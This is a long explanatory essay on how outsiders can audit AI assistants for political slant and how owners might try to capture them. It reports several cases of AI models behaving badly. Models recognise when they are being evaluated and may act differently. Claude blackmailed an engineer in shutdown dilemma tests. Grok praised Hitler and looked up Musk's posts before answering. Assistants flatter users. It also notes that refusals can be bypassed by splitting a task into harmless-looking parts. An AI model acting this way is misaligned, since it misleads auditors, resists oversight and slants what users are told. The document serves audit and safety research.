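An assistant has no fixed text to compare across versions, because it can answer the same question in many ways. A critic instead has to collect a sample of answers from each version, sort them by which way they lean, and compare the share that leans each way. This shows changes only on the subjects the critic asked about. It also requires answers from the old version, which nobody outside the provider can collect once the provider has withdrawn it.

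Suppose that half of an assistant's answers about raising the minimum wage lean in favour, and that the next version raises this share to 55%. A standard formula gives *n*, the number of answers to collect from each version:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the old and new shares. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% if nothing has changed (5% significance), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real (80% power). With the shares in the example:

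*n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,560*

If the share rises from 50% to 60%, about 385 answers per version are enough to detect the change. A rise to only 51% would take about 39,000 per version, because a difference one tenth as large needs about 100 times as many answers.

An auditor can do this cheaply. At $10 per million tokens, 3,120 answers of 500 tokens each would cost about $16, and another model could sort them. But a reader who asked ten questions a day about the minimum wage would need more than five months to collect enough answers from each version, and the provider may well replace the model before then. A reader who asks once before the revision and once after learns almost nothing about the change. The second answer will be more favourable than the first 27.5% of the time and less favourable 22.5% of the time, and the two will lean the same way the other 50% of the time.

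An audit costs more as it covers more subjects. Someone who tests a hundred subjects at 5% significance should expect about five false alarms even if the provider has changed nothing. A stricter threshold solves this but requires about 3,700 answers per subject from each of the two versions, or about 740,000 in all. A university or newspaper could still pay for that, but the audit would not find changes on subjects it didn't test.

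### An audit in users' own accounts

The formula assumes that everyone draws from the same pool of answers, but an assistant that remembers its users gives each of them a somewhat different pool. Researchers at Princeton University tried to measure the difference just before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit with 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all of which had competitive Senate races. The participants installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their own accounts. Some questions were about candidates' positions, the current administration or local election news, and others asked for advice, such as whom to vote for in Texas if the cost of living matters most.

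The extension asked each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on, so that it could draw on the user's earlier conversations, and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans). They saw all four answers together in random order and did not know which ones had used memory. Asking twice in each setting let the researchers subtract the ordinary randomness of the answers:

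*memory effect = average gap between a memory-on and a memory-off answer − average gap between two answers in the same setting*

If answers with and without memory differed by 0.6 points on average, and two answers in the same setting differed by 0.5, memory would account for the remaining 0.1. The researchers found an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, which is also about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale.

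With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved toward the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, but some answers changed much more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off and one rated −3, recommending the Democratic candidate, with memory on. For a Republican in Ohio who asked about prescription drug costs, turning memory on moved the rating from −1.5 to 0. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on.

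Most of the slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasized. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources, although Tameez (2026) quotes them in Nieman Lab as finding that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

The researchers warn that these preliminary numbers may change. The comparison may understate personalization, because ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. But it may overstate personalization for typical users, because people who agree to install a researcher's browser extension in the last days of a campaign may have talked to ChatGPT about politics more than most, leaving more political information in its memory.

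### How a user's slant could hide an owner's

In the Princeton audit, the slant of an answer depends on the user's politics rather than the owner's. A provider that wanted to help one party would be unlikely to push Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions. It might profit from telling customers what they like to hear, but the audit has no evidence that any provider intended this, and an assistant that adapts to its users could produce the same result unintentionally.

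Personalization could still hide a provider's bias toward one party. Suppose memory moves answers 0.08 points toward each user's party (about 0.10 standard deviations), and the provider then moves everyone's answers 0.10 points toward the Republicans. Democrats would get answers at +0.02, which look neutral, and Republicans would get answers at +0.18, which suit them, so neither group would have much reason to complain. If two users compared their answers and found a difference, they would probably attribute it to memory, and the provider could truthfully say the same.

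An auditor who recruited equal numbers from both parties would get an average of +0.10. With enough answers, the auditor could detect the central slant by comparing that average with the earlier one or with a reliable standard of neutrality. Audits of party lean depend heavily on such a standard. The Princeton researchers' main comparison would miss this slant because it would be present with memory on and off, so subtracting one result from the other would remove it.

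A slant that the provider applied only to some users would be harder to find. If it raised the share of answers favouring one candidate from 50% to 60%, but only for the 5% of users who seemed undecided, the share among all users would rise by just half a percentage point. An auditor who sampled users at random would need about 157,000 answers per version to detect that change, while one who knew which users were targeted would need 385 of their answers per version. A group of 160 participants would include only about eight of those users. There is no sign that any provider has done this, but no audit so far has been large enough to rule it out.

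### Why developer interfaces can mislead an auditor

Memory doesn't affect most audits, because auditors send their questions by program through an API. According to *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025), querying a copy of a chatbot this way is faster, probably cheaper, and allows many more questions, but the results may not match those of the real product. The paper recommends that auditors at least run a small manual audit of the real chatbot to check.

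A chatbot's website and its API can give considerably different results even without memory. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their websites and the closest matching APIs, within seconds of each other. They used new accounts with memory turned off. Across nine standard tests, the APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. For GPT 5.4 Thinking the gap was 4.6 points, about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 when both ran through the API. An auditor who collected the "before" answers through an API and the "after" answers from the website could therefore mistake the change of interface for a new model.

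One of the nine tests measured behaviour close to the kind that matters for capture. It used posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute, paired each with a version that reversed the moral roles, and measured how often a model sided with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points worse on the website than through the API, so a researcher who tested only the API would have greatly underestimated how much the product people were using flattered them.

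Wang and colleagues then tried to make the APIs behave like the websites. When they added system prompts that had circulated publicly, the answers became about as inconsistent as those on the websites, but the average gap in accuracy, counting gaps in either direction, only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Adjusting the randomness and the amount of reasoning did not close the gap either. The cause may be filters, routing or other parts of the product, or the websites may have been running different snapshots, but outsiders cannot tell which.

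Auditors can't apply one fixed correction to API results, because an assistant tested through an API can look better or worse than it does on its website. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested how GPT-4o and GPT-5 respond to users with conspiratorial or delusional ideas, in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model wrote the user's side, research assistants pasted it into ChatGPT's website, and a program sent similar conversations through the API. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse on the website than through the API. These differences appeared even though OpenAI offered these particular API models so that people could evaluate the chatbot's behaviour.

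Kirgis and colleagues also tested one API model twice, two months apart, and its behaviour reversed. Each combination of model and interface had only 14 conversations, and the two human graders agreed only moderately, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Even so, the reversal suggests that a test result may not describe the same product months later.

Auditing the real product takes longer. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid burdening the providers or looking like bots. At that rate, the 1,560 answers in the minimum-wage example would take about 31 hours per version. Auditing through users' own accounts is slower still, because someone has to recruit the users, and a provider's terms may forbid automating the browser.

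### When the model recognizes a test

A book gives every reader the same words, but an assistant's reply depends on all the text it receives, which can include signs of a test. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, in 96% of episodes the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a report by 凤凰网科技, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

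A model can recognize a test without changing its answer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared OpenAI's safety tests with similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation had no significant effect. Telling it what the evaluation was for had a large effect, in one direction if the description was correct and in the opposite direction if it was wrong. All six models studied did worse in the tests than in real use, so at least these models were not behaving well just for the tests.

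Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes that passage alongside Anthropic's own figures for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, the company's reviewing system linked signs of test awareness inside the model to a substantive choice. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates the size or direction of these effects. A model that became more cautious in tests would mislead an auditor differently from one that became more even-handed.

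This evidence all comes from tests of safety and alignment, which often use contrived situations. A plain question about tariffs may contain far fewer signs that it is a test. But a thousand balanced questions on abortion, guns and immigration make an audit's purpose obvious, and purpose made the difference in Hsu and Arnesen's experiment. A provider could also exploit the problem deliberately by training an assistant to give balanced replies to anything that resembles a questionnaire and slanted ones in ordinary conversation. Audit questions are harder to detect when they are sent from real accounts, among requests for recipes and cover letters. The Princeton audit came close to this, although it asked who should win a Senate race four times in a row, which few people do.

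### Comparing value statements

Because an assistant's answers vary, critics can compare something more stable. Suppose somebody suspects in September that an assistant has become less sympathetic to trade unions since June. The most convenient text to check is the provider's value statement, if it has one. According to McMullan and Frazier, only Anthropic and OpenAI publish stand-alone value statements that they also use in training. A reader can piece together much of an equivalent for Google from several company documents, while xAI publishes its raw system prompts.

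Everyone who opens a value statement reads the same words, so its versions can be compared line by line, like editions of a reference book. If the provider keeps each dated version public, a critic can list every sentence added or removed between June and September. A new sentence about labour disputes would prove that the company had changed its stated aims, and roughly when. A company that quietly deleted a promise of political neutrality would have trouble explaining the deletion, even if nobody could show that any of the assistant's answers had changed.

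An unchanged value statement proves much less than an unchanged encyclopedia entry. Both Claude's Constitution and the Model Spec tell models to prefer information from reliable sources. A provider could stop treating union publications as reliable without changing the wording of either document. Outsiders also can't verify that the model they are using came from the published document. A value statement is closer to the Soviet decree of 1949 than to the encyclopedia that the decree ordered. A historian who had only the decree would not know what the editors printed about Spain.

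Critics can also draw test questions from a statement. This is easier with the Model Spec, which pairs its principles with sample prompts and examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers. If the assistant keeps giving answers that the document marks as unacceptable, the critic has shown that the assistant doesn't match the statement, though the cause could be either poor training or deceit. Passing these tests is weaker evidence of a match, because the sample prompts are the easiest ones for a provider to train on. Claude's Constitution explains its values at length and leaves more to judgment, so two careful readers might disagree about whether a lukewarm paragraph on unions violates it.

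McMullan and Frazier think a US law requiring companies to publish such documents would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. Such a law would give critics more texts to compare, but a company could comply by publishing a statement so vague that it never needed revising.

### Saved answers

The critic could also look for answers that somebody collected in June. The largest known collection of this kind was made during the 2024 US presidential election. Researchers put more than 12,000 prompts to 12 models almost daily from July to November and collected over 16 million responses, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*. The project's paper, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), came with a public release of the data, so anyone who distrusts its conclusions can check the answers.

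Sixteen million answers, spread evenly, come to about 110 per prompt and model, or 55 before and 55 after an update halfway through. With one prompt, that is only enough to detect a very large change, such as a rise from 50% to 75%. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes 1,560 answers per version, which thirty prompts on the same subject would provide, as long as they all measured the same thing.

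An archive can show that a model's answers changed between two dates, but the reason is harder to prove. *How AIs responded to the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (Zhao, 2025) reports significant shifts that coincided with both model updates and campaign events. *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) reports that the traits models associated with the candidates also changed over time. Kamala Harris became a candidate only in July, so any system that received new information ought to have described her differently by November.

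With twelve models in the archive, researchers can partly separate these causes, as the economists did with China's textbooks. If every company's models change their answers in the week of a debate, the debate is a good explanation. If only one company's models do, and the news was the same for all, that company probably changed something, though the comparison doesn't show what the company wanted. The comparison also fails if all the companies made the same change at about the same time.

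An archive only has answers to the questions its makers chose. If none of the 12,000 prompts touched on trade unions, the critic in September can't go back and ask about them. Keeping the full answers helps a little, because someone may later notice a pattern that the original researchers didn't think to score. It also lets auditors grade old and new answers with the same AI judge. Otherwise, an update to the judge could look like a change in the assistant.

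MIT researchers began a similar project for the 2026 elections. MIT News' *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes it as an effort to document what major AI systems tell people about elections. The researchers told the New York Times that it was too early for definitive conclusions about bias or accuracy, and that they were still working out how to analyse the data rigorously, according to Hsu's article of the same title. Collecting the answers first is sensible, since the researchers can improve their analysis later but can't recover answers they didn't save.

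### Retired models

The critic needs the assistant as it was in June. A preserved model could answer questions about trade unions that nobody had thought of at the time, which makes it the closest equivalent to an old encyclopedia on a library shelf.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to keep, for at least as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, wrote in November 2025 that this went beyond anything seen at other AI labs, but that practical access to the old models remained unsolved. Storing weights costs little, but keeping a model available to the public ties up computers, and Anthropic says the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

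Anthropic's *Model deprecations* acknowledges that retirement cuts researchers off from models they need for comparative studies, and says the company hopes to make past models public again at some point. A retired Claude model normally leaves public use while its weights stay with the company. One exception is Claude Opus 3, which was retired on 5 January 2026 but remained available to all paying users, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* presents it as the first model to go through the full retirement process.

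An auditor with access to both versions could get fairly close to a line-by-line comparison. A program could put the same 10,000 questions to the old and new models, twenty times each, and rank the questions by how much the answers differed. This first round would take 400,000 answers. Many of the largest differences would be due to chance, so the auditor would then collect new answers to only the top-ranked questions. This method can reveal a change that nobody suspected, if one of the 10,000 questions comes close to it.

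Even so, the old weights are only part of the old assistant. If the slant against trade unions came from June's system prompt, the filters or the ranking of search results, the preserved model might not show it. An auditor would also need a copy of those parts, and no provider has promised to preserve them as Anthropic has promised to preserve weights. An old model's training data also won't cover a strike that happened later, so its answers on recent events would differ from the new model's for reasons unrelated to slant.

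Comparison also depends on who holds the copy. Soviet readers could keep the old Volume V because it was in their own homes. Anyone can likewise keep an open-weight model, but Anthropic holds Claude's weights and decides who may run them. Someone who had captured the company could refuse researchers access or keep them waiting.

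## How precisely owners can set an assistant's values

Someone who captured a company would control both its old weights and its new ones, but might still not get the assistant they wanted. An editor who deletes the word "great" from an article about Beria gets the same article without that word, whereas an assistant's owner writes an instruction or picks training examples and then has to question the assistant to find out what the change did. If the results are hard to predict, capture may be harder than it was in print, because the owner can end up with too little slant to be useful or so much that everyone notices.

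### Grok in July 2025

The best-documented attempt to change an assistant's politics began in June 2025, when a user on X objected to Grok's statement that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", a claim several studies support. Elon Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly", according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

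xAI also rewrote the system prompt, on 6 or 7 July depending on the account. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, describes the new text. Grok was to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, provided it could substantiate them.

At first Musk seemed to get what he had asked for. With the mid-May prompt, Grok had declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the July prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more incidents. It also told a user that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental".

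On Tuesday 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In another thread, it claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. xAI apologized and blamed a software update rather than the new instructions. According to its account, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the updated software ran before the language model and was independent of it. xAI said old code in the update made Grok susceptible to X users' posts, including extremist ones, for 16 hours. The Decoder instead links Grok's posts to the instruction to be politically incorrect, which xAI withdrew for a time.

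If the instruction caused Grok to praise Hitler, one sentence with a sensible condition attached produced something no company would ask for. If the old code caused it, the episode mainly shows careless engineering, which a more careful owner could avoid. Both may have contributed, and outsiders can't separate their effects. People who take comfort from the episode as proof that nobody can slant an assistant discreetly are assuming that the instruction was the cause.

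Heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after the antisemitic posts moved Grok's political answers sharply to the left, and that xAI reversed it within days. On 11 July the company told Grok not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media. Grok, which had said on 8 July that the number of genders was "potentially infinite", now called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two. On 15 July xAI restored Grok's permission to be politically incorrect. The company had changed the prompt about four times in ten days, which looks more like trial and error than editing.

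### Right on the economy, left on abortion

The New York Times later measured the effects of these changes. Its reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. They recreated earlier versions of the chatbot by adding the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates.

By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. But its answers to about a third of the questions, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, had moved to the left, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The Decoder's summary says only that these answers still leaned left, which could be true even if they hadn't moved. heise online agrees with FlowingData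 and adds that the gap between subjects grew.

At least 21 answers shifted in the direction Musk seemed to want, and about 14 shifted the other way. An editor who ordered a more conservative encyclopedia would not expect a third of the articles to become more liberal.

Part of the problem was the instruction itself. Nobody outside xAI knows exactly what result the company wanted, and its stated aim was neutrality. An instruction to distrust the media and think independently contains no position on abortion, so the model had to supply one from its training. When an xAI employee told Grok what to say about one subject, as in the "white genocide" edit of May 2025, Grok said it, even to people who had asked about baseball. Owners can therefore give a specific instruction, which works on its subject but looks damning to anyone who reads the prompt, or a general one, which looks harmless but has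 effects they can't fully predict.

The Times also tested a version sold to businesses, without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. In the summer of 2025, most of Grok's slant on X seems to have come from a few sentences that xAI could replace in minutes. The Times could detect this because it changed only the prompt, which also means it would have missed the effect of the old code.

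Grok sometimes looked up its owner's views by itself. When the news agency AFP asked it to name, in one word, the side it supported between Israel and Palestine, it searched Musk's posts before answering, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. Asked about the New York mayoral election, Grok checked the polls and then Musk's posts, and warned that one candidate's proposals could "conflict with Elon's vision". It denied having instructions to consult Musk, and it didn't cite him in most of its answers to AFP. AFP's test can't show whether anyone at xAI intended this. Either way, an assistant that looks up its owner's opinions can follow a change in those opinions without a new prompt.

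### Two audits of Grok 4.3

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reported that, of seven chatbots given political quizzes, only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted. This suggests that xAI had some success in changing Grok's politics. Two larger tests in 2026 examined how far it had succeeded, and their results seem at first to disagree.

Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reports that the Washington Post asked six models more than two dozen questions about American politics, requesting answers of no more than 30 words. A reporter marked each answer as containing left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than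 right-leaning ones.

Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reports that 40% of Grok's answers were wholly left, 33% wholly right and 27% both. A single answer from OpenAI's model made up 3% of its total, so there were about 30 questions, and Grok gave about two more left answers than right ones. The Post asked every question five times to check that the models were consistent, but a slightly different list of questions might still have reversed the result.

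A team led from Chalmers University of Technology prepared the far larger Swedish test for the parliamentary election of September 2026 (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*). The team combined each of 107 policy proposals, most of them from popular online voting guides, with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech, a press release or a social media post. Each combination had three versions, one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea. Six models produced about 148,000 texts.

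Another AI model sorted the texts by how far they supported the proposal, and the researchers converted the labels to a scale from −2 (only arguments against) to +2 (only arguments for). On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts wholly in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 wholly against, and refused three times. Its position was therefore:

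*(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) ÷ 74 = −0.46*

The other five models averaged +0.83. Similar gaps appeared on migration and crime:

| Proposal, neutrally worded | Grok | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Make health and school staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Allow deportation of people with dual citizenship | +1.55 | +0.68 |
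| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
| Allow prison sentences for children | +1.40 | +0.63 |

The plus signs in the last column don't indicate conservative opinions, because the models tended to support whatever proposal they were asked to write about. This is how the other five could favour both a third legal gender and repealing the law on changing gender. Grok did this the most, and on 50 of the 107 proposals most of its texts were wholly supportive. This tendency may explain some of its support for deportation and burqa bans, but not its opposition to a third gender, since agreeing with that proposal would have meant taking the liberal side.

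When Bruinsma and colleagues compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties, Grok was almost equally close to the Social Democrats and the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party. The other five models were closest to the Social Democrats. None of these differences between parties was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Human checks of how the AI had sorted the texts were also unfinished.

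The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* shows that the Post also tested Grok 4.3, so a difference in model doesn't explain the disagreement. Much of the disagreement arises because the two findings measure different things. The Post counted left and right arguments and found slightly more on the left, while the main Swedish finding was that Grok differed from the other models. A model with 40% of its answers on the left and 33% on the right is far to the right of one with 80% and 3%. Both tests therefore place Grok to the right of most of its rivals, but neither places it consistently on the right.

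The choice of subjects explains more of the difference. Schaul's examples include the electoral college, campaign spending and single-payer health care, in which the state pays everyone's medical bills. Grok's largest departures in Sweden were on migration, crime and gender, so a list with fewer of those subjects would make it look more liberal. The political midpoint also differs between the countries, since support for publicly funded health care marks a speaker as left-wing in America but hardly in Sweden. Finally, a 30-word answer leaves little room for a second side, unlike an essay. Anthropic complained that the Post's format didn't reflect how people use its products.

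A third test supports the Swedish result. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Biased answers from Grok mostly favoured the right, and those from the other three mostly favoured the left, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

A match between an owner's opinions and an assistant's answers does not prove that the owner arranged it. Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish researchers, attributes the pattern to Musk in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), pointing out that he has said he wants Grok closer to his own views. The Decoder notes that in the Post's test Grok's answers on trans rights were wholly right-leaning, in line with Musk's public position, and suspects a deliberate intervention. If so, the company had learned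 to control Grok's answers on at least one social subject, a year after its prompts had moved the answers on many such subjects the wrong way.

Neither audit tested Grok as people use it on X. The Post used the API with its own system prompt, and the Swedish team sent single requests through OpenRouter. In 2025, Grok had resembled its rivals when run without xAI's instructions, but in 2026 it differed from them even in these conditions. xAI may have moved some of the slant from the prompt into training, where people reading the published prompts wouldn't find it. But the questions differed between the two years, and xAI could have added hidden instructions to the API.

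The Post also tested Arya, a model from the right-wing social network Gab, which advertises its "Christian values and conservative principles". Half of Arya's answers were wholly left-leaning and 3% were wholly right-leaning. This suggests that Gab failed to make Arya conservative, but if Gab relies on a system prompt to do that, the Post may have removed Arya's conservatism by supplying its own prompt.

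### How far training carries over

An owner who finds prompts too imprecise can train the values into the model. Training takes longer, but it changes how the model responds when no instruction covers the subject. It is worth the effort only if what the model learns from some situations carries over to others, because nobody can train a model on every question people will ask.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). An earlier test had put models in invented dilemmas where they could get their way by acting unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such tests. The researchers then wrote about 10,000 scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, and trained the model on them. Although these closely resembled the test, misbehaviour fell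 only to 15%.

They then changed the examples so that the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values. The assistant behaved the same way in these examples as before, but the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data. Equally good results came from a very different set of examples, in which the assistant gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma but faced none itself. Three million tokens of this material matched the result of about 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test.

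Training on the advice also improved the model's behaviour in a broader audit, where training on near-copies had not helped. Training on documents about Claude's Constitution and stories about AIs that behave well also improved behaviour in new situations, and in one experiment it cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

The results suggest that if someone wanted an assistant to favor a government or company, training it on approved answers might change little beyond those answers. Teaching it why the government deserves loyalty, or why the company's critics are unreasonable, might also slant its answers on subjects the training didn't cover. This is a guess, because Kutasov and colleagues studied misconduct by older Claude models, not political or commercial slant. Loyalty to a government might spread to new subjects more or less easily than honesty does.

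Anthropic's own staff don't count on carry-over. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey leads work on what happens inside the models, which now includes finding out why Claude has done something unwanted. This account is broadly consistent with that of Kutasov and colleagues, who had selected the methods that worked from others that didn't.

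Training can also change behavior it wasn't meant to change. Researchers have found that a model trained to write code with malicious flaws starts behaving badly in unrelated conversations. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Claude's Constitution, discusses a possible reason in a talk at Yale Law School (Joe (2026)). Models first learn by predicting what people wrote, so a model may respond to new training as if working out what sort of person would act that way, and then imitate that person. Carlsmith stresses that the evidence for this is early and far from rigorous.

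If the idea is right, an owner who trained an assistant to deceive users about one subject could end up with an assistant that deceives people about many, including the owner. That would make capture harder and attempts at it easier to notice. But an owner might avoid this problem by training the assistant to act like a loyal press officer, who is pleasant and truthful but never volunteers bad news about the employer. Models are trained on a great deal of press officers' writing.

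Owners do not always know what they have trained, either. Harmful training data can pass a provider's safety screening.

This imprecision protects the public less if the owner only wants answers to be slightly more favorable to one industry. Such an owner can tolerate a lot of error, as long as the answers shift in the intended direction on average and none of the mistakes make the news.

### How many people have to go along

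Rewriting a reference book took a great many people, and each of them could refuse, talk or do the job badly. If each person involved had a 1% chance of exposing the change, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so is:

*chance of exposure = 1 − 0.99ⁿ*

where *n* is the number of people. With one person it is 1%, with 20 it is 18%, and with 1,000 it is a near certainty.

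The Great Soviet Encyclopedia had thousands of contributors, but that didn't stop its changes. The formula depends on people deciding independently, and under Stalin they were all afraid of the same thing. Most of them also had nothing to expose, since a specialist in animal husbandry who added a quotation from Marx saw only his own article. A large staff limits an owner mainly where people can refuse without ruining their lives. Even there, they don't have to rebel openly, since a teacher who dislikes a chapter in a new textbook can hurry through it.

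One person may be enough to change a system prompt. xAI blamed individual employees for the unapproved edits to Grok's prompt in February and May 2025 (Nolan reports this for the February edit). If the company was telling the truth, these cases also count against the owner's control, because someone without authority could change what the assistant told the public. Neither edit lasted, though. A change stays in place only if colleagues approve of it, don't check, or prefer not to ask about it.

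Training needs more people, but perhaps not many more. Carlsmith says very few people write documents like Claude's Constitution, with input from many others in the company. Without such a document, different teams would each shape part of the model's behaviour. Putting everything in one text makes the model more coherent and gives the public something to read, but it also means a new owner would need fewer people to agree.

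AI is also taking over some of the technical work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, such as deception and flattery. The agents read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, and tried again. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The improvements carried over to tests the agents hadn't used and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

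The AI agents in the experiment were removing faults, and they had public tests to measure their progress. An owner who wanted to add a slant could write a similar test in an afternoon by listing questions and their preferred answers. Nobody appears to have tried this, and the experiment used models small enough to retrain in half an hour. But if the approach works for a leading assistant, an owner might one day need hardly any human accomplices, as long as the AI agents were willing to help.

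### Whether the assistant can refuse

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners attempting a coup ordered the special forces unit Alpha Group to storm the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering. The commanders refused, and the coup collapsed. MacAskill and Davidson use the case to argue that it will matter whether AIs help with coups and rigged elections once they do work that people could have refused to do. The same concern applies when AIs do the work of authors and editors, who could also have refused.

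Under Claude's Constitution, as Carlsmith describes it, Claude should take care to avoid harmful concentrations of power, including by Anthropic. Claude may refuse an order from the company, say why, and stop working, which Carlsmith compares to conscientious objection and to a boycott. It may not go further and resist, for example by copying itself elsewhere or interfering with its own training, and it must accept Anthropic's legitimate decisions to correct it or shut it down.

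A refusal could hinder revision, because providers now use their models to write training material. In the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude drafted the dilemmas, reviewed them, and rewrote the answers to fit the Constitution. Leaving out the rewriting step raised the misbehaviour rate from about 1% to 19%. An owner who wanted to use the same process to make Claude favour a political party would have to ask Claude to write the propaganda, and Claude might decline, as an honest contributor to an encyclopedia might.

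Whoever trains an assistant to refuse can train the refusal out again, though an owner may not need to. MacAskill and Davidson acknowledge that users can get around an AI's character by rewriting its system prompt, retraining it or splitting a job into parts that look innocent. For example, an owner could ask an assistant to make hundreds of paragraphs about a minister more concise, one at a time, and no single request would look suspicious. The owner could also use a different model. Carlsmith says the Constitution covers only Anthropic's main production models and may not apply to others, such as research models or models made simply to follow instructions.

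Still, a refusal that an owner has to remove is better than none, because removing it takes time and involves more people, some of whom may object. If the provider has publicly promised that its model will not help the company seize power, deleting that promise would make the news. Carlsmith imagines the reaction if Anthropic replaced its long document with an order to do whatever its chief executive says. He also admits that a company could change the document without telling anyone, and that protests might achieve nothing.

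A stronger safeguard would be an assistant whose values are hard to change. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a model can relate to its constitution. It can follow whatever the document says, so that its behaviour changes whenever someone edits the text. Or it can adopt the values as its own, as people do with what their parents taught them, and no longer consult the document. Anthropic aims for the second. A new owner would have to retrain such a model to change its values, because editing a few sentences wouldn't be enough.

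But the same firmness would hinder an honest owner. If the Soviet editors of 1950 had had an assistant trained to protect the encyclopedia from political interference, it might have refused to help when they later added the volume with more truthful biographies. It would have had some reason to refuse, because the changes did suit Khrushchev. An assistant's makers are also wrong about some moral questions today, probably without knowing which ones. If they make its values too hard to revise, they preserve those mistakes.

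Mistakes can also last in less dramatic ways. MacAskill and Davidson point out that staff may resist changing what they have always done, that the public gets used to how AIs behave, and that each generation of models helps build the next. A slant that nobody defends could survive for years because the next model learns from material that contains it.

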